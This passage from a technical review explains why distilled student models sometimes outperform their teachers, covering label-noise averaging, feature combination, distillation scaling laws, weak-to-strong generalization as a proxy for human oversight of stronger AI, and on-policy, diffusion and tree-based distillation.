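So the disagreements Stanton and colleagues measured are partly systematic. But exaggerated confidence does not reliably indicate a better student, since it also appeared on ImageNet, where distillation lowered accuracy. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect that distillation hurts accuracy when the teacher has not fitted its own training data. A ResNet-18 reaches only 78% accuracy on the ImageNet training images, and a student that learns even less in the weak directions would fall further behind.

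They tested this idea with two ResNet-56 teachers on CIFAR-100, one that classified every training image correctly and one that had fitted only half the training set. The first teacher improved its student, while the second made its student worse. Switching to the true labels partway through training helped the second teacher's student but hurt students of the first. This suggests that Cho and Hariharan's ResNet-18 may have benefited from finishing on the labels because its teacher had not fully fitted the training set, and not necessarily because the ResNet-18 was small.

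In the linear model, a teacher that had fitted its labels completely would have a factor of 1 in every direction, so its student would copy it. This seems to conflict with the experiments, where the best teachers had fitted all their training images. The likely explanation is that a classifier can get every training image right without fitting the labels completely, because its probabilities can still be some way from 0 and 1.

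Pham and colleagues give a related explanation, based on experiments rather than a proof. They found that distilled students reached flatter minima than their teachers, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less. This would fit their strong results with SAM, which is designed to find such minima. This finding does not explain why imitating a teacher leads to a flatter minimum.

Label smoothing is a regulariser that mixes each true label with a small equal probability for every class. Lu and Liu calculated that label smoothing should help a language model most on easy tokens, where the model is overconfident, but they measured the largest gains from distillation on hard tokens. This is good evidence against treating distillation as a kind of label smoothing, but not against explaining it as regularisation that suppresses weak directions more than strong ones.

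### Averaging out wrong labels

A network can be far more accurate than the labels it learns from. Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Said What*, trained a small network on 50,000 MNIST digits after randomly replacing some of the labels with wrong ones. Its test error was 1.01% with correct labels, 2.29% with half of the labels wrong, and 8.23% with 80% wrong.

This works because the wrong labels are spread over nine classes. When 80% of the labels are wrong, 20% of the images of a 7 are still labeled 7, and each other label appears on only about 9% of them, so the right label remains the most common. Guan and colleagues call the source of the labels the "teacher" and point out that its errors have to be random.

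A trained teacher's errors are not random in this way. *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (2024) analyses a simple classifier that predicts each label from an average of the noisy training labels, giving more weight to those of similar examples. This averaging removes much of the noise, and the remaining mistakes depend on the example. The paper proves that a second model trained on these predictions can still be more accurate than the first.

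Suppose, for example, that five similar photographs all show cats, but one is labeled "dog". If cat counts as +1 and dog as −1, the average label is 0.6. Suppose also that each network's output for an image is half the image's own target plus half the group's average target.

| | Four correctly labelled cats | Mislabelled cat |
|---|---|---|
| Label | +1 | −1 |
| Teacher's output | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Student's output | +0.7 | +0.2 |

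The teacher still classifies the mislabelled cat as a dog. The student learns from the teacher's outputs, which also average 0.6, and classifies all five correctly, though it is less confident about the other four. The correction also matters for new photographs that closely resemble the mislabelled one.

If two of the five labels are wrong, the teacher's output for the mislabelled cats is −0.4 and the student's is −0.1, so the student repeats the mistake. *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (2026) similarly proves that, in its model, the student corrects none of the flipped labels once their share passes some threshold below one half. A student whose predictions moved further from the teacher's, in the same direction as the ordinary distilled student's, could still correct them all.

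Averaging does not remove systematic errors. Suppose every photograph of a black cat is labeled "dog", and all five photographs in the group show black cats. Every target is then −1, so the group average is also −1, and the student learns the mistake with full confidence. This can happen even when 20% of the labels in the whole dataset are wrong.

Hara and Hino cite earlier work by Miyoshi and Okada in which a student outperformed an imperfect teacher if the learning rate was suitable. In those models the teacher's imperfection was random, so the student could average it out. But Hara and Hino's own teacher cannot represent part of the true task. Averaging cannot recover that part, and the harm grows with the complexity of the task.

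*How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) proves that in linear regression, even random noise in the teacher's outputs raises the student's expected error and makes separately trained students disagree more. Averaging reduces this noise but does not remove it. For instance, in an ordinary linear regression with 10 parameters and 1,000 examples, random noise in the targets adds about 1% of its variance to the average squared error of the fitted values.

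### Combining different features

Self-distillation also improves accuracy on CIFAR, where few labels are wrong. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) attributes this to differences in the features that networks happen to learn. For example, a photograph of a car may show wheels, windows and headlights, any one of which is enough to recognise the car.

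In their simplest example, each of two classes has two useful features. Of the images, 80% contain both features, 10% contain only the first, and 10% contain only the second. A network quickly learns whichever feature its random initial weights favour, which is enough to classify 90% of the training images. The remaining images are too few for it to learn the other feature, so it memorises them. Its accuracy is then 100% on the training images and 90% on new ones.

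Another network with different initial weights has an even chance of learning the other feature. An ensemble will therefore probably learn both and can pass them on through its soft targets. Some images contain a weak trace of another class, such as a car headlight that looks a little like a cat's eye. An ensemble that has learned this cat feature might give car and cat scores in the ratio 2 to 0.1, while a network that has not gives 2 to 0. To reproduce the 0.1, the student has to learn the feature, even though it already classifies the image correctly.

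In this account, self-distillation works like a small ensemble. The student learns one feature by itself and the teacher's feature from the soft targets. The chance that it misses a particular feature falls from a half to a quarter, so the error in the example falls from 10% to 5%. Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version of this for two-layer convolutional networks. If μ is the share of images with only one clear feature, a single network has an error of about 0.5μ and a self-distilled one at most 0.26μ. An ensemble and a student distilled from it both have almost no error.

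Their CIFAR-100 results agree with the direction of the theory but not its size. The single-network figures are averages over ten runs.

| Network | Single network | Self-distilled | Student of ensemble | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 71.66% | 73.14% | 73.74% | 76.85% |
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.38% | 78.12% | 79.03% | 81.13% |
| ResNet-28-10 | 81.51% | 83.56% | 83.81% | 84.69% |

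According to the theory, self-distillation should close about half the gap between a single network and the ensemble, and distilling the ensemble should close nearly all of it. In these three cases self-distillation closed 29% to 64% of the gap, and distilling the ensemble closed only 40% to 72%.

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested whether real images have several usable features. They trained new networks on the output of a middle layer of a finished network, then gave each new network only an eighth of that layer's channels. In one case, the average accuracy of single networks fell by 6.9 points, but their ensemble's accuracy fell by only 1.4, so different subsets of channels must have contained different useful information.

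Pham and colleagues object to this account because a second round of distillation rarely helped in their experiments. If each student adds its own features to its teacher's, later generations should keep improving, with errors of 0.5μ, 0.25μ, 0.125μ and so on. The theorem also assumes that the student trains on the labels before imitating the teacher, whereas the born-again students started from random weights and were never trained on the labels.

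Other experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li count against the view that regularisation alone explains the improvement. They distilled kernel models, which fit weights to a fixed set of features and closely resemble the models that Mobahi and colleagues analysed. Self-distillation improved three of nine kernel models on CIFAR-10 but all six neural networks. They set a harder test for the kernel models, comparing each distilled model with the best of ten undistilled ones, but the ability to learn new features still seems to matter.

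### Faster training towards the same solution

Distillation might also help a student without giving it a better solution to converge to. In *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026) studied generalised linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression, in a setting where the teacher receives all the input variables and the student only some of them. They proved that the student converges to the same solution whether it is trained on the teacher's predictions or on the labels, but that its gradients are less noisy with the teacher's predictions.

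Suppose the task is to predict whether patients have a disease. Among patients who look identical to the student, half have a true probability of 0.7 and half have 0.5, and only the teacher can tell the two groups apart. The student's best prediction for all of these patients is 0.6. It can reach this by averaging either the real outcomes, which are all 0 or 1, or the teacher's probabilities.

But individual outcomes are much further from 0.6 than the teacher's probabilities are, with an average squared distance of 0.24 rather than 0.01. Training on the teacher's probabilities therefore reduces the variance of the gradients near the solution by a factor of 24, and in the long run the student needs about 1/24 as many steps to reach the same precision. The benefit is largest when the labels are unpredictable and disappears when they are certain.

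In the theorem for unlimited data, the teacher is the best possible model of its kind and has more information than the student, so the student cannot outperform it. If the student were given the same variables as the teacher, it would become an exact copy. The theorem can therefore explain why distillation improves a student, but not why a student would outperform its teacher.

Xie and colleagues also prove that the two students converge to the same solution on a fixed, finite dataset. This still leaves several ways for distillation to improve the final model:

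- The proofs describe training that continues indefinitely. Real training stops, and the student with less noisy gradients will usually be closer to the solution when it does.
- On a finite dataset, the shared solution is the one that best fits the training data, which may not be the best one for new data. A student that stops early can do better than one that gets there, and the teacher changes the path it takes, as in the linear model of Nagarajan and colleagues.
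- The teacher must itself have fitted the same data fully. A teacher that stopped early, used regularisation or saw other data would give its student different targets and a different solution.
- These models have a single best solution. Deep networks have many, and a less noisy path may lead to a different one.

Xie and colleagues found the predicted speed-up in experiments. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, distilled logistic-regression students approached the best solution in fewer steps at all three student sizes. They also trained a small GPT-2 language model with a medium-sized one as its teacher, on text grouped by how uncertain the next token was. The distilled student reached a given loss in fewer steps in every group, and the reduction was largest where the next token was least certain. This matches the gains on hard tokens that Lu and Liu measured.

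Their second model, in which the student is trained to find the main component of a matrix, also has the same best solutions with and without a teacher. The teacher supplies the matrix without its smaller components. Under certain conditions, gradient descent then needs fewer steps because the student no longer has to suppress those components.

Real teachers do not know the true probabilities. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) shows that a teacher's probabilities reduce gradient noise only if their errors are smaller than the randomness of the labels. If an outcome has a true probability of 0.7, its label has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A teacher that is typically wrong by 0.2 has a variance of 0.04, so it is less noisy than the labels. For an outcome with a probability of 0.99, the label variance is about 0.01, and a teacher that is typically wrong by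 0.1 offers no advantage because its variance is about the same.

### Strong and weak teachers in one model

In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine several of these ideas in a linear model. Like Nagarajan and colleagues, they track how quickly a model learns in each direction. A model that sees each labelled example once can learn only the directions whose eigenvalues exceed a threshold, which is roughly inversely proportional to the number of examples. Below that threshold, the signal is too small to separate from the noise.

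A strong teacher can help its student learn directions below that threshold because the teacher has already separated the signal from the noise in the labels. When the teacher is no stronger than the student, its outputs contain noise from its training. The student can filter out some of this noise and reach a lower error than the teacher.

Wu and colleagues therefore find that distillation improves the student when the teacher is strong, and that the student outperforms the teacher when the teacher is weak. In their analysis, the student also trains on inputs that the teacher never trained on. The born-again image students had no such inputs, so the filtering result does not fully explain why they improved.

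### Which explanations could apply to FitNets

The FitNets students had a different design from their teacher, so theories that assume the student and teacher are the same kind of model cannot explain the students' whole margin over the teacher. Some of these theories could still explain part of the gain from distillation.

Easier optimisation is the explanation that best fits the hints, because the deepest students failed to train without them. It also fits Mishkin and Matas's later finding that FitNet 4 could exceed its distilled accuracy with better initial weights and no teacher. But the mechanism differs from the one in Xie and colleagues' theorem, where the student's difficulty is noisy gradients. The 2014 networks probably failed because almost no signal passed through their layers.

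Romero and colleagues proposed regularisation as an explanation, and it could have acted in either stage of training. But the second stage also used the true labels, and Pham and colleagues describe theoretical work showing that true labels weaken the regularising effect of self-distillation. Averaging out wrong labels probably contributed little, since CIFAR-10 has few of them.

The student may also have combined its own features with the teacher's. The hint passed on some of what the teacher had learned, and the layers above the guided layer started from random weights and could have found features the teacher missed. Allen-Zhu and Li's theorems do not cover hints or networks of different depths, and the published FitNets accuracies cannot show which features the student used. A 19-layer student might also have learned features that a five-layer teacher could not represent, even without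 a hint.

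## How model size and data decide whether the student wins

A student much smaller than its teacher usually performs worse than the teacher, and a better teacher can make the student worse. A larger student can outperform its teacher, even when the teacher's outputs are its only training targets. But a large student trained on enough of its teacher's predictions ends up copying them.

### When a better teacher makes a worse student

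In 2019, Cho and Hariharan reported that larger and more accurate image classifiers often made worse teachers. They concluded that small students could not mimic large teachers, a problem now known as the capacity gap. Their remedy was to stop the teacher's own training early.

*Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant* (2019) proposed adding a medium-sized network that learns from the teacher and then teaches the student. *A Survey on Recent Teacher-student Learning Studies* (2023) describes one of the experiments, which used a two-layer student and teachers with four to ten layers. Deeper teachers did not always produce better students, but adding an assistant helped. Using several assistants in a row helped more but took more time and memory. However, Cho and Hariharan had also tried distilling in a sequence of steps and found it ineffective, so assistants are not a dependable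 solution.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) prove in *Distillation Scaling Laws* that a capacity gap can arise in a simple model. The teacher and the student each approximate a target by adding up basic patterns, and each has a limit on the total size of its weights. The teacher can use more patterns than the student.

Suppose the target consists of four patterns, each with a weight of 1, and the squares of a model's weights can add up to at most 1. A teacher that can use only the first pattern gives it a weight of 1, and its squared error is 3, from the three missing patterns. A teacher that can use all four gives each a weight of 0.5, and its error is 4 × 0.5² = 1. A student that can use only the first pattern copies that pattern's weight from its teacher. The student's error is 3 with the weaker teacher and 0.5² + 3 = 3.25 with the stronger one, because the stronger teacher gives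 the first pattern less weight to make room for patterns the student can't use.

The same study found a capacity gap in small neural networks trained on an artificial puzzle. A student with 256 units in each hidden layer first improved and then got worse as its teacher became wider. Giving a 512-unit teacher more training data had a similar effect, so a teacher can become too good for its student without becoming larger.

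### A scaling law for distilled language models

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of data it trains on. To find one for distillation, Busbridge and colleagues trained language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of web text. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, at a temperature of 1, and trained on different text from the teacher. In the runs that compared student sizes, training one student took up to 3 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

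They first fitted a law for models trained on text without a teacher:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that remains however large the model and its dataset are. The other symbols are fitted constants. With the published values, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens has a loss of about 2.37. A model half that size reaches the same loss with about 55 billion tokens.

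The law for a distilled student starts from the teacher's loss, L_T:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T/(d₁L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A′/N_S^α′ + B′/D_S^β′)^γ′

L̃_S is the loss the student would reach if it trained on the same amount of text without a teacher. The constants come from 697 training runs, and the predictions are accurate to about 1%.

The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss. The two models in the example above should therefore be equally good teachers, although one is twice as large. The law also includes the capacity gap. As the teacher improves, L_T falls but the amount added to it grows, eventually faster than L_T falls. In the experiments, students also matched their teachers less closely as the teachers improved.

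### Larger students overtake their teachers, then fall back

In the runs with teachers of up to 2.72 billion parameters, students larger than their teacher reached a lower loss than the teacher when they had enough compute. This result comes from the measured losses, since the formula always puts the student's loss above the teacher's. If the formula's 1% accuracy also holds for the students that won, their leads were small, at most about 0.025 for a loss of 2.5.

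The student's lead also disappears with more data. Busbridge and colleagues varied the amount of distillation text from 8 billion to 512 billion tokens. With enough text, the larger student's loss rose again towards the teacher's. A larger model can represent everything its teacher computes, so with enough examples it learns to reproduce the teacher, including its errors. Stanton and colleagues had seen a similar effect when they trained image classifiers on extra images.

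This explains the student's final performance but, as Busbridge and colleagues acknowledge, not why it outperforms its teacher. One possible reason is that the student filters out a weak teacher's noise, as it does in Wu and colleagues' linear model.

### When training on text alone is better

The scaling laws also allow a direct comparison between distilling a student and training the same student on text alone. The answer depends on whose computation counts towards the budget:

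| Computation included | Better method for the student |
|---|---|
| Student's training only | Distillation on small budgets, no difference on large ones |
| Student's training and running the teacher | Distillation on small budgets, no difference on large ones |
| Student's training and the teacher's training | Text alone, with almost no difference on very large budgets |

The table assumes the best possible choice of teacher. With any other teacher, training on text alone eventually produces a better model than distillation. Distillation does not change which functions the student can represent, so with unlimited data it cannot produce a better student than the best of those functions. Xie and colleagues cite this finding as a reason for their work on training speed.

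The budget at which the advantage disappears is higher for larger students. Distilling a student with 500 million parameters to a loss of 2.4 took about three-quarters of the compute needed without a teacher. For a 10-billion-parameter student with a loss of 2.2, it took about half. (The paper gives these savings for the case that includes the teacher's training, but this contradicts its own conclusion that distillation is always less efficient in that case. They probably apply to a teacher that already exists.)

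These results may not carry over to image classifiers. Busbridge and colleagues note that Beyer and colleagues found that very long distillation worked best for images. The networks in that work trained on the same images many times, as the FitNets students did, whereas the language models trained mostly on new text.

### Strong students with weak teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied students that were far more capable than their teachers. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest had about ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest. The experiment had three steps:

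1. Train a small pretrained model on the true labels for a task, then use it to label new examples.
2. Train a large pretrained model on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on the true labels, to estimate the best it could do.

The main measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

share recovered = (student − teacher) / (large model trained on true labels − teacher)

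A share of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and a share of 1 means the teacher's mistakes did not harm the student.

A smaller image experiment shows how this measure differs from the margin over the teacher. The teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were simple classifiers added to two networks trained with DINO, a method for learning from unlabeled images.

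| Pretrained network | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Accuracy with true labels | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

The ViT student beat its teacher by the larger margin, 7.6 points against 4.1, but recovered a smaller share of its gap because the gap was larger. It would have scored another 10.7 points if trained on true labels, so it resembles the weakly taught DenseNet, which also beat its teacher but would have done better without it.

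### Results on language, chess and chatbot replies

In almost every setting, the language-model students beat their teachers, but the share of the gap they recovered varied widely:

| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary training | Most successful change |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment | More than 20%, often above 50% for the largest students | A reward for confident predictions |
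| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest teachers, above 40% when the models were close in size | Intermediate models |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the replies without labels |

The first change adds a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the teacher's labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median share recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It slightly hurt smaller students.

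In chess, a larger student recovered less of the gap when the teacher stayed the same. Burns and colleagues therefore had the small model teach a slightly larger one, which taught a larger one still, and so on. This chain, the teacher-assistant idea in reverse, improved the chess results but gave only small gains on the language tasks and none on the chatbot replies.

For the chatbot replies, the share recovered rose by roughly 10 to 20 points when the student was first trained to predict the text of the conversations, without seeing which replies people preferred. No single method worked well on all three kinds of task.

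### Knowledge from pretraining

The student in weak-to-strong training has already learned far more from pretraining than its teacher has, whereas a FitNets student started from random weights. The weak labels mainly have to show the pretrained student which task to do.

One finding that supports this explanation is that, on many of the language tasks, the largest models did about as well with just five correctly labelled examples in the prompt as they did after training on true labels. They must therefore already have had much of the knowledge they needed.

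Burns and colleagues also found that training the student on the teacher's labels made the right answers easier to read from its internal features, even though many of those labels were wrong. A linear classifier trained with true labels on the student's original features had an average accuracy of 72%. When they first trained the whole model on the teacher's labels and then repeated the test, accuracy rose to 78%. Training the whole model on true labels gave 82%.

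### A model of humans supervising stronger AI

Burns and colleagues designed the experiment to study a future problem. Developers use human judgements to train AI systems, but people may not be able to judge the work of a system much more capable than they are. For example, a system might write a million lines of complicated code that no human could check reliably. In the experiment, the small model stands in for the human supervisor.

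The researchers describe two ways in which their experiment may be too optimistic:

- Future systems will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so they may copy human mistakes more easily than the large models copied the small ones.
- The pretraining text came from people and probably contained answers to some of the tasks. Abilities beyond the human level would have no such examples and might be harder to draw out.

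The image experiment partly addresses the second concern, because the DINO networks were pretrained without class labels. The first concern is harder to dismiss. The poor results on chatbot replies are also a bad sign, since predicting human preferences is a standard step in training chatbots. Burns and colleagues conclude that training on human feedback may work poorly for superhuman systems unless the methods improve.

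### When the student learns the teacher's mistakes

The students copied some of their teachers' errors. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before the student had seen all the data once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the share recovered by 15 points, but finding that moment requires the true labels, so this is not a usable method.

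Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller models.

One test on science questions controlled the kind of error directly. The teachers were linear classifiers that could use only some of a model's features, while the students could use all of them. The students could therefore reproduce every mistake, and they barely improved on their teachers. When random errors replaced these systematic mistakes at the same overall accuracy, the students were much more accurate than their labels.

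In a more extreme test, they added the teacher's answer to every question the student saw, so the student only had to copy it. The average share recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2% without the reward for confidence, and from about 80% to 4.6% with it. A strong student therefore gains little from its own knowledge when copying the teacher is easier.

*A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) also reports that strong models learned to copy their weak teachers' mistakes, which limited the strong models' accuracy. It recommends transferring a general concept that the strong model can already represent, instead of training the strong model on the weak model's individual answers. With this approach, weak models helped GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini adopt a new persona and improve at mathematical reasoning.

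### Theories of weak-to-strong learning

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a student with 60% accuracy can reach 75% by learning from a teacher with 70%. It proposes that this happens because each model has knowledge the other lacks. Its experiments cover 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks.

Suppose the teacher answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and the student initially answers 60. If they have 40 correct answers in common, together they answer 90 questions correctly, so the student could pass 70 by combining the teacher's correct answers with its own. If all 60 of the student's correct answers are among the teacher's 70, combining them gives only 70, and the student can beat the teacher only by generalising better from the labels.

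Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, identify three ways for a student to win in simple mathematical models:

- The teacher has too little regularisation, and the student's own regularisation compensates for it.
- The student's regularisation suits the true pattern better than the teacher's does.
- The student learns easy features of the task from the teacher, and uses its broader pretraining to learn harder ones that the teacher cannot represent.

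The third is closest to Burns and colleagues' explanation. The first two could also help a student with no pretraining.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, relate the student's expected advantage to how much its predictions differ from the teacher's. They find that the student is more likely to outperform its teacher if it approximates an average over the teachers that training could have produced. Suppose the right answer is 5, and three equally likely teachers would predict 3, 5 and 7. A student that learns their average predicts 5, even if its actual teacher predicts 3. If all three would predict 3, averaging doesn't help. In the paper's analysis for squared error, a larger student can get closer to this average.

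In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) calculate how much a student can improve on its teacher in two-layer networks with random features, where the student is stronger because it is wider. For one family of targets, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so reducing the teacher's error tenfold would reduce the student's a hundredfold. This is the best rate that an earlier general result allows. With other targets or stopping times, the wider student improves less on its teacher or not at all.

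### Students that learn from their own outputs

In ordinary distillation, a student language model learns from text that people or its teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. If the student makes a mistake in 1% of its tokens, the chance of at least one mistake in a 100-token answer is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The student may never have learned how to recover from one.

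On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the answers. The teacher then gives probabilities for each next token, and the student adjusts towards them. Li, Jiang and colleagues trained their list-writing students this way. The student gets new information about the situations its own choices lead to, but that information still comes from the teacher.

The usual objective, reverse KL, is lowest when the student matches the teacher exactly, so it does not directly reward a student for doing better. But when the student can't match the teacher, it can favour concentrating on the teacher's most likely answer. Suppose a teacher gives a probability of 0.6 to the right answer and 0.2 to each of two wrong ones. If the student must always give the same answer, its reverse KL is ln(1/0.6) ≈ 0.51 for the right answer and ln(1/0.2) ≈ 1.61 for a wrong one. The student therefore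 learns to give the right answer every time, while a teacher that samples its answers is right only 60% of the time.

This advantage would disappear if the teacher also always gave its most likely answer. It would become a disadvantage if that answer were wrong. A fair comparison therefore has to use the same method to choose both models' answers.

How well a student does also depends on how it is measured. In the pretraining experiments of Busbridge and colleagues, forward KL consistently gave better students than reverse KL, as judged by their loss on real text. That loss heavily penalises a model for ruling out a plausible continuation, while a test that scores only the final answer does not.

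A teacher with access to the solution to a problem gives the student a real chance to improve on the model it started from, but it can also harm the student's reasoning, as Kim, Luo and colleagues found.

### Diffusion students that need fewer steps

*Beyond Single Tokens* (Hoogeboom, Ruhe and colleagues, 2026) reports students that beat their teachers at generating images and text. The models use discrete diffusion, which starts from hidden or random tokens and replaces them with better ones over many steps. For images, each token is one colour value of a pixel.

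The teacher predicts all the tokens in a step independently, which causes errors. For example, if two coins must always land the same way up, a model that gives each a 50% chance of heads and draws them separately gets a mismatch half the time. Taking many small steps reduces this problem, because later tokens can depend on earlier ones, but it slows generation.

The student learns to produce good samples in a few steps. A third network, the auxiliary model, helps by learning to predict what the student tends to produce. If the teacher gives a token a higher probability than the auxiliary model does, the student is producing that token too rarely and learns to produce it more often. For instance, if the teacher gives grey a probability of 0.3 at some pixel and the auxiliary model gives it 0.1, the student becomes more likely to produce grey there.

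For models that start from hidden tokens, the student also receives random noise as an input. In the coin example, the noise could determine heads or tails, so the student could confidently predict the same side for both coins. On CIFAR-10 with 16 steps, adding noise improved the student's FID from 14.7 to 5.3.

| Task | Starting tokens | Teacher's best score | Teacher's steps | Student's best score | Student's steps |
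|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | Random | 7.5 | 1,024 | 3.7 | 32 |
| CIFAR-10 images | Hidden | 6.4 | 1,024 | 3.5 | 64 |
| Text | Random | 0.313 | 512 | 0.310 | 16 |
| Text | Hidden | 0.275 | 256 | 0.225 | 32 |

Lower is better for every score. The image scores are FID. The text score measures how differently the weights of GPT-2, an older language model, would change if it were trained on the generated text instead of real text.

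The students clearly beat their teachers on images, and on text with hidden starting tokens, but the other text result was almost a tie. Better generators than these teachers were also available. Standard diffusion models reach an FID of about 3 on CIFAR-10, and an ordinary language model that writes one token at a time scored 0.061 on the text measure. With only four steps, the student that started from hidden tokens was much worse than its teacher on both images and text.

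Hoogeboom and colleagues attribute the students' success to the change in training objective. The teacher's objective penalises missing any kind of example in the data, so the teacher spreads its probability widely. The student learns from its own samples in a way that resembles reverse KL, which moves it towards the most typical examples.

Sharper sampling explains only part of the student's lead on text. A common way to sharpen a model's output is to exclude its least likely tokens. For the models that start from hidden tokens, this improved the teacher's score at 256 steps from 0.672 to 0.275, where lower is better. At 16 steps, the student still scored better than the teacher both without the exclusion (0.558) and with it (0.236). The student's ability to coordinate several tokens at once may explain some of the remaining difference.

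A perfectly trained student would generate exactly the same distribution as the teacher. Hoogeboom and colleagues therefore expect a student that is ahead to get worse again at very high step counts, as it approaches the teacher's performance.

### Tree students that stay below their teachers

Most students still have less capacity than their teachers and do not outperform them. Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues (*Pocket Foundation Models*, 2026) distilled large transformers for tabular data into sets of 300 small decision trees. The transformers read the whole training table for each prediction, which takes at least 151 milliseconds on a GPU. The trees take about 2 milliseconds on a CPU, which is fast enough to check card payments for fraud.

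Across 153 datasets, the best teacher averaged an AUC of 0.908, and its student, built with the XGBoost method, averaged 0.882. These tree students generally kept 97% to 98% of their teacher's AUC. The figure in the paper's abstract is 96.5% because it compares the student with whichever teacher was best on each dataset.

These percentages make distillation look more effective than it was. XGBoost without a teacher already had an AUC of 0.872, 96% of the teacher's. Distillation raised the AUC by 0.010, which closed about 28% of the gap.

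The trees did win on some datasets. Tanna and colleagues give details for three:

| Dataset | Features | CatBoost (trees without a teacher) | Teacher | Distilled trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cmc | 9 | 0.721 | 0.766 | 0.774 |
| kc2 | 21 | 0.750 | 0.763 | 0.768 |
| internet-ads | 1,558 | 0.978 | 0.972 | 0.950 |

On the first two, the students' extra information may have come from the way the teacher labelled the data. If the teacher's input table includes an example's label, the teacher simply repeats it. The researchers therefore split the data into five parts and labelled each with a teacher given only the other four. The student learned from the true labels and all five sets of predictions, which may have averaged out some of the individual teachers' errors. But the leads are only 0.008 and 0.005, from single runs on small datasets, so chance could explain them.

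On the third dataset, ordinary trees were already better than the teacher, and distillation made them worse. The problem was a poor choice of teacher rather than a capacity gap. Across all the datasets, better teachers generally produced better tree students. Tanna and colleagues report the same ranking for every kind of student, but their small neural networks are an exception. These averaged an AUC of 0.846 with the second-best teacher and 0.842 with the best.
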